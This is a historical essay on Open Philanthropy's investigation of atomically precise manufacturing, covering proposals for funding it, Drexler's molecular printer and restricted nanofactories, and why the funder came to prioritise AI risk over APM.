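Drexler favoured the first. He wanted a philanthropist to convene meetings that would assess whether nanofactories are feasible, compare ways of developing them and draw up a roadmap. Battelle, the Foresight Institute and other sponsors had already produced a roadmap in 2007 with several US national laboratories, but Drexler said it had little visible impact, perhaps because it had the wrong sponsors, lacked influential participants and made unfocused recommendations. Jones thought a very specific roadmap would not be useful while both the obstacles and the goal were so uncertain.

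A consensus might also speed up development. Drexler hoped that his meetings would mobilise people and money to build the technology, and that mainstream funders would then take over from philanthropists. Phoenix proposed a meeting where experts would check his analysis of the dangers. They would decide whether a secret state programme would probably lead to devastating war, and whether APM was too dangerous to pursue even in the open. Such a group could advise against development, an option that Drexler's plan did not include.

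Policy research could cover arms control and the effects of APM on the economy, surveillance and AI. Drexler told Beckstead in October 2014 that a large effort would be premature, because it would have little effect until more people accepted that APM was feasible. By January 2015 he thought it would help to start the conversation fairly early, but he still doubted that the ideas would gain political support without that acceptance.

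He thought governments could probably control access to nanofactories much as they control access to nuclear weapons, but that they had no effective way to stop someone from developing one independently. He therefore advised countries to run cooperative and transparent programmes. He also worried that a debate centred on arms control would lead governments to see APM mainly as a weapon. Jones thought it was more useful at this stage to discuss what people wanted from nanotechnology than to guard against its risks.

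Policy research would at least be cheap. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022; EA stands for effective altruism), Snodin very tentatively suggested that two or three people should be spending at least half their time on the subject within three years.

Drexler also made the most specific safety proposal in the investigation, at a time when the field had no technical safety agenda. Manufacturers would build "restricted" nanofactories that could make only a narrow range of safe products, and might carefully widen that range later. A user would find it very hard to convert one into a weapons factory without tools that were already about as dangerous as a general-purpose nanofactory. The proposal works only if nobody else has such tools, and Drexler accepted that ensuring this would be mainly an institutional problem. The restrictions would probably do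 more to stop a terrorist who buys or steals a nanofactory than a government that builds its own, so they do little about the arms race Phoenix described.

The third option was to pay for development. Beckstead wrote that, by Jones's estimate, about $150 million over ten years would "significantly grow the field". In the interview notes, Jones's estimate is that £10 million a year for ten years (roughly $150 million in total at mid-2015 exchange rates) would "likely be enough to lead to progress in the field", which is a weaker claim than the report's.

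The figure is also a poor guide to the cost of APM, because Jones would have spent the money on soft nanotechnology. He would have funded a leading theorist of molecular machines, chemists to find a fuel for such machines, and experts in chemical computing. He doubted that this work would lead to the hard machinery of a nanofactory.

The main objection to funding development is that it might bring the dangers sooner. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether faster progress would be desirable and thought it important to weigh the risks and benefits before funding it. Marblestone, however, worried that the field was developing too slowly because scientists neglected near-term uses in computing and medicine. Phoenix thought APM could provide cheap solar power and save people who die because they lack access to existing technologies.

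The effect of a grant depends largely on whether Jones or Drexler is right about why progress has been slow. If the science is the obstacle, $150 million would probably do little good or harm. If the field mainly lacks direction, the same sum might bring nanofactories years closer, and they could arrive before anyone had worked out how to control them. A funder could try to avoid this danger by speeding up defensive technologies instead, and Beckstead asked whether any existed that could neutralise weapons made by nanofactories. Phoenix's view that attack would be much easier than defence is a reason to doubt that this would work.

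Marblestone recommended monitoring. A foundation would periodically review the science, the risks and benefits, and the level of commercial and government interest, and then decide whether to fund anything. It would also learn how people and governments respond to a new technology. Monitoring is cheap and cannot hasten the danger much, but it does not by itself reduce it, and it would fail in the case Phoenix feared most.

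### What Open Philanthropy decided

Beckstead recommended no grant and wrote that APM "does not yet pose a significant risk". He did not rule out a later grant or say which of the four options he preferred.

One of Beckstead's ten open questions was whether a funder could do anything useful now to reduce the risks directly, rather than speeding up progress or getting better at forecasting it. Most of his interviewees' proposals fell into the latter two groups. The main exception was policy research, which he thought might be better left until scientists agreed on whether APM was feasible. He also asked whether promoting APM would raise or lower the risks, and how well meetings would work in building a consensus. Without answers, there was little basis for choosing a grant, and waiting was reasonable if the interviewees were right that the danger was distant and would be visible in advance.

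### The molecular printer

Open Philanthropy returned to the subject on September 1, 2016, when Beckstead, by then a programme officer for scientific research, and the scientific adviser Daniel Martin Alarcon spoke to Marblestone and Drexler about a workshop the two men had recently helped to organise. The workshop was about the molecular 3D printer that Drexler wanted to build first on the soft pathway.

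The printer would build with blocks about a nanometre across, each containing a few hundred atoms. Its head could activate sites where drifting blocks would bind, as Drexler had described in 2015, or hold a block against the growing structure until the two bonded. In self-assembly, the parts must encode where they belong, but the printer would get that information from outside, so its blocks could be simpler and serve many purposes. A few milligrams of components might yield about a trillion printers, all working in step.

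The workshop's participants struggled to find a use for the first printers. Most concluded that researchers could reach any modest practical goal by more conventional methods, and that ambitious goals would be too hard for a first project. By the second day they agreed that a working printer would attract strong interest as a milestone, whatever it made. Mark Johnson, whose office at the US Department of Energy had helped pay for the workshop, suggested that a prototype could probably get funding without a practical application.

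Marblestone estimated that a serious attempt would cost about $50 million, since several successful laboratories would have to change their research priorities, at about $10 million each over five years. Drexler thought that three to six research groups could develop an effective prototype for $10–20 million a year over three to five years, or $30–100 million in total. Both wanted several laboratories to work on each technical problem because any one laboratory's approach had a considerable chance of failing.

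These were the most concrete figures the funder had received, and the proposal raised the old objection more sharply. The first printers would pose no obvious danger, since they might not make anything of wide economic use. But Marblestone and Drexler thought a printer would probably reduce the further time and money needed to achieve APM. Open Philanthropy's published notes contain no mention of weapons or any other danger from APM, and no decision to fund the work.

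Web searches found no later grant for APM from Open Philanthropy or its partner Good Ventures, though the searches may have missed one. They covered the topic and the names of Drexler, the Foresight Institute and Christian Schafmeister, a chemist at the workshop who made rigid building blocks suited to such a printer. The nearest match is Good Ventures' *University of Minnesota — Nanomaterials Research (Claudia Schmidt-Dannert)*, a $150,000 grant in December 2018 for genetically programmable surface coatings, which are nanotechnology but not APM. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes a much larger award, from July 2018, to the institute where Drexler had been working in 2016. Beckstead investigated that grant, and by January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed about $12.3 million. The money was for AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy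 (the study of what most affects humanity's long-term prospects), and the description does not mention APM.

Another funder, the Foresight Institute, has since taken up part of the agenda. Its call for proposals *AI-first science* offers support for AI methods of nanoscale design and assembly, and invites work on defensive applications and safety frameworks for advanced nanotechnology.

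## How the study relates to the choice of AI as a priority

Open Philanthropy's staff began investigating AI before they interviewed anyone about APM, and they had ranked AI above APM before they published a report on either. Because the APM report came out first, the study can look like a precursor to the focus on AI in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Open Philanthropy's *Research Reports* dates the APM report to June 5, 2015, and the first AI report to August 11. When Holden Karnofsky explained the choice of AI in 2016, he mentioned APM only in passing, as one of several possible developments against which AI stood out.

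### AI was on the list first

The people who became effective altruists were interested in AI long before Open Philanthropy existed. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalled meeting several of them in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. They introduced him to the risks of advanced AI and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit working on those risks. He thought the subject deserved more serious attention, but he was sceptical of MIRI and published a long critique of it in 2012. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments, and he assumed that the experts had good replies they were not bothering to make.

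In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013*, Shulman, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the funder a reason to single out AI. He argued that even a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction or permanent collapse, because people could recover as the nuclear winter became less deadly, whereas a dangerous AI system would become more capable with time. The notes do not mention nanotechnology.

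GiveWell began its shallow investigation of AI in January 2014, seven months before the first APM interview. By June, Berger's leading contenders among the global catastrophic risks were, in order of preference, biosecurity, geoengineering and AI. He thought each might carry at least a 1% risk of extreme harm within 50 to 100 years, and philanthropists were giving very little to any of them. Berger warned that the staff might choose their priorities before studying nanotechnology.

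Of the three contenders, Berger was least sure about AI. Most academic AI researchers did not seem to regard the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. However, he had never seen credible researchers defend this lack of concern in a rigorous public assessment. He thought such an assessment could be worth funding even if it concluded that most researchers were right. He guessed that AI would get less money than the other two contenders.

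Karnofsky added a note to the post saying he found AI more promising than Berger did, "to a fairly substantial degree". He accepted that expert opinion was a reason to think there was little useful preparation to do yet, but he thought the stakes were large enough to justify work with a relatively low probability of having any impact. He wanted to know whether researchers were inactive because they had good grounds for confidence or because they had neglected something that might help, and he guessed it was neglect.

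Berger and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about what to make of experts who showed little interest. Berger would have funded work to find out whether the experts were right, while Karnofsky already suspected that they had not looked into the question.

### How AI became a priority

Over the next year Karnofsky became convinced that his guess was right. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI much more intelligent than people might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and could even cause human extinction. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication, thought its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem,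 and Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling. He concluded that no established field had expertise on these risks, so AI researchers' silence was not evidence that they had an answer.

The staff had paused their own investigation of AI risks when they heard that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, was planning a conference on the subject for January 2015. Two people attended for Open Philanthropy. Afterwards, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk promised $10 million to fund such work.

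In March 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* on catastrophic risks described the conference as a major reason the staff had changed their minds about AI. They now considered it "highly important and worthy of investment", though they were unsure how much room Musk's gift had left for other donors. Biosecurity was their top priority, and AI was in the next group, with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. APM was in neither group, although the staff had finished investigating it and would publish their report about three months later. They informally rated the overall risk from AI as high and from APM as medium, and had heard no strong ideas for reducing the risks of APM.

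Musk's gift left plenty of room for other funders. The Future of Life Institute received about 300 applications requesting a total of nearly $100 million, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records a grant of $1,186,000 to fund more of them. In September 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) announced that AI had become a higher priority. The same post mentioned the newly published APM report and said that staff did not plan to prioritise the subject "in the near future".

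In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky made AI a major priority for the coming year. He also hoped to recommend at least $10 million in biosecurity grants, but did not plan to prioritise any other global catastrophic risk, including APM. Daniel Dewey would work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who had written the APM study, would both give it significant time. Karnofsky gave a practical reason for Beckstead's move to AI. He expected the first year of intensive work to need more than one specialist, and Beckstead was one of the few senior generalists available.

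Karnofsky made the full case on May 6, 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years. He feared that people would misuse such systems, or that a very capable system would cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. Few people with a background in mainstream AI research were working on these dangers, and he had come to think that some of the technical problems were ready to work on.

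Karnofsky acknowledged weaknesses in this case. He worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community formed an echo chamber, and that preparing for something so distant and poorly understood might be futile. He wrote that AI would still have been a focus area without the 10% estimate, but a less urgent one. The post does not mention APM.

### Why AI and not APM

A companion post published the same day, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), came closest to comparing APM with AI. It listed other developments that might transform the world, including very cheap clean energy, mastery of human biology and radically better manufacturing (for example, through APM). Karnofsky thought AI stood out over the next 20 years or so because the field was making striking progress, a few more breakthroughs might be enough to produce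 transformative technology, and nobody could name a clear obstacle. He thought this combination was "fairly unique to AI".

APM did badly by this standard. Nobody had built even the first machine on Drexler's pathway, and his critics could name obstacles, such as the missing chemistry and the gap between floppy biological machines and rigid ones. But Karnofsky did not make that contrast explicit, and he admitted that he had not investigated many of the alternatives to his satisfaction.

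Those are the reasons the funder gave. Other differences between the causes probably mattered too, but the reader has to infer them from the two investigations.

Neglectedness probably did not lead the staff to choose AI over APM, because APM was at least as neglected. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in August 2015, lists MIRI's 2014 revenue as $1,237,557 and the Future of Humanity Institute's annual budget as about $1 million, some of which went to other risks. Chris Phoenix guessed that the whole world's spending on APM was also about $1 million a year. Musk's gift alone was ten times that amount.

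AI and APM also raised a similar military concern. Amodei suggested for the AI report that if one country expected a rival to make a military advance with AI, this could upset nuclear deterrence. He thought this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of AI. Phoenix had told GiveWell much the same about nanofactories. But an AI system might also cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. Drexler thought APM carried no such risk on a large scale, because it was a matter of small-scale chemistry and mechanical devices.

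This difference helps to explain another one. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in January 2015 that AI had a technical research agenda for safety and that APM had none. The AI report lists examples of what such research could do:

- enable systems to learn people's goals, so that programmers need not write them by hand;
- help systems recognise when their predictions might be badly wrong;
- make their decisions easier for people to understand;
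- keep them reliable in unfamiliar settings.

A funder could pay a computer scientist to start on any of these in 2015. Drexler's main safety idea for APM, the restricted nanofactory, depended mostly on institutions. Karnofsky was more hesitant about comparable policy work on the misuse of AI because it might encourage premature regulation. APM therefore resembled the part of the AI problem that he found harder to fund. He never gave this as a reason for passing over APM, but it fits the staff's remark that they had heard no strong ideas for reducing its risks.

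Sceptical experts were a problem for both causes. In each field, most scientists had dismissed or ignored the alarming scenario, and few had studied it closely. With AI, the staff could see from the reception of *Superintelligence* and the 2015 conference whether the sceptics had strong arguments they had not yet made. With APM, the staff had only five interviewees and two official reviews from about a decade earlier.

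The staff also studied AI much more closely than APM. In early 2016 they asked 35 AI researchers to talk about their plans, and by May they had held 25 of these conversations. By then, Karnofsky had thought hard about timelines for a year. Beckstead's report on APM was a brief first look. Open Philanthropy therefore never compared two equally well-studied causes, though this doesn't make the ranking wrong, since the staff needed some way to decide which causes to study further.

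### Amodei and the link through computing

In January 2015, Dario Amodei joined Beckstead for the second interview with Drexler. Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was then a research scientist at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI laboratory and a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. The notes record only the points Drexler made, not what Amodei asked or thought.

Amodei was already involved with AI risk in 2013, when he went with Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, another adviser, to discuss MIRI's strategy with its staff. In 2016 Karnofsky named Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah as the people he had consulted most about when transformative AI might arrive. Amodei advised on both investigations, but there is no evidence that what he heard about APM influenced the choice of AI.

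Drexler did tell them that APM could affect AI by making computing far cheaper. He estimated, conservatively in his view, that it could cut the power needed for a given computation about a millionfold. A nanofactory might build arrays of billions of processors, each running at 1 gigahertz, occupying a few cubic microns and using less than a microwatt. A billion of them would draw up to

10^9 × 10^-6 W = 1,000 W,

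about as much as a small electric heater. Since a cubic millimetre contains a billion cubic microns, the processors themselves would fit into a few cubic millimetres. All that heat would have to escape from something the size of a peppercorn, which is why Drexler expected cooling to be the main limit on large, fast arrays.

Bostrom made the same connection a month before the APM report came out. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), he described three existential risks from nanotechnology: better hardware that could speed up the arrival of powerful AI, an arms race, and grey goo. The last two troubled him most. He also thought faster progress towards nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk overall, which is a further argument against paying to develop it.

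Neither Open Philanthropy's AI report nor Karnofsky's case for prioritizing AI uses the hardware argument, though it could have given anyone worried about AI a reason to worry about APM too. AI has since advanced a long way on conventional chips.

### APM's standing among effective altruists since 2015

Nanotechnology seems to have been one of the most discussed existential risks until about 2010, and by August 2020 people on the Effective Altruism Forum were asking why interest had faded. If that impression is right, the decline began well before Beckstead's study. But his finding that a close observer would probably see the danger coming gave people a reason not to return to the subject, and Howie Lempel, a former employee of the funder, repeated it in one such discussion.

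Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made the most serious attempt to revive interest with his 2022 post on nanotechnology strategy. He guessed that there was a 4–5% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040, though he stressed that this estimate was unstable, and a 20–70% chance that it was feasible even in principle. These guesses imply that if the technology is feasible, the chance of its arriving by 2040 is between about 6% (4 ÷ 70) and 25% (5 ÷ 20), so much of the doubt about timing is doubt about feasibility.

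He also estimated that the equivalent of about one person was working full-time on nanotechnology strategy. The careers advisers at 80,000 Hours thought at least two or three people should be doing this work. They based their 2022 profile of the problem largely on Snodin's post and the Open Philanthropy report, so it is not an independent assessment. They were unsure whether developing APM would be good or bad overall, and thought nuclear weapons or transformative AI were more likely to pose an existential threat.

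In its profile, 80,000 Hours first rated APM "Potentially top depending on fit", but by late 2025 it had changed this to "Sometimes recommended". The explanation beneath the rating is almost the same in both versions, so the change may reflect new labels more than a lower opinion of the cause.

AI meanwhile became a large programme at Open Philanthropy. An older version of its AI page already listed more than 240 grants. The funder still concentrates on the worst risks. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* argues that philanthropy is needed because companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety.

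### Whether AI could bring APM closer

AI may affect progress in APM more than APM affects progress in AI. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that unexpectedly strong progress in AI could lead to unexpectedly fast progress on almost any of the other developments he listed, including APM. His definition of transformative AI includes systems that could do all the work of human scientists in developing another world-changing technology.

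This is an argument for working on AI first, and 80,000 Hours extended it. Automated research might greatly shorten the path to APM, but it would also transform the world in other ways, so work done on APM today might be irrelevant by the time APM arrived. But faster research would weaken the case for waiting, because it would leave less time between the first warning signs and the danger.

How much AI would help depends on what is limiting progress on APM. Drexler gave Open Philanthropy a list of useful preparatory work, and every item was a task for computers: a design language for APM devices, quantum-chemistry models of the reactions, a catalogue of molecular parts, and designs for products such as solar cells. AI could plausibly speed up all of these. It should help most on the soft pathway, where Drexler sees design as the main difficulty.

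There is less reason to expect quick results on the hard pathway, where the main difficulty is fabrication. Karnofsky contrasted AI with the life sciences, where slow experiments cause clear delays, and mechanosynthesis looks more like the life sciences. An AI system might propose thousands of promising reactions in a day, but a person or an automated laboratory would still have to try them under a microscope tip.
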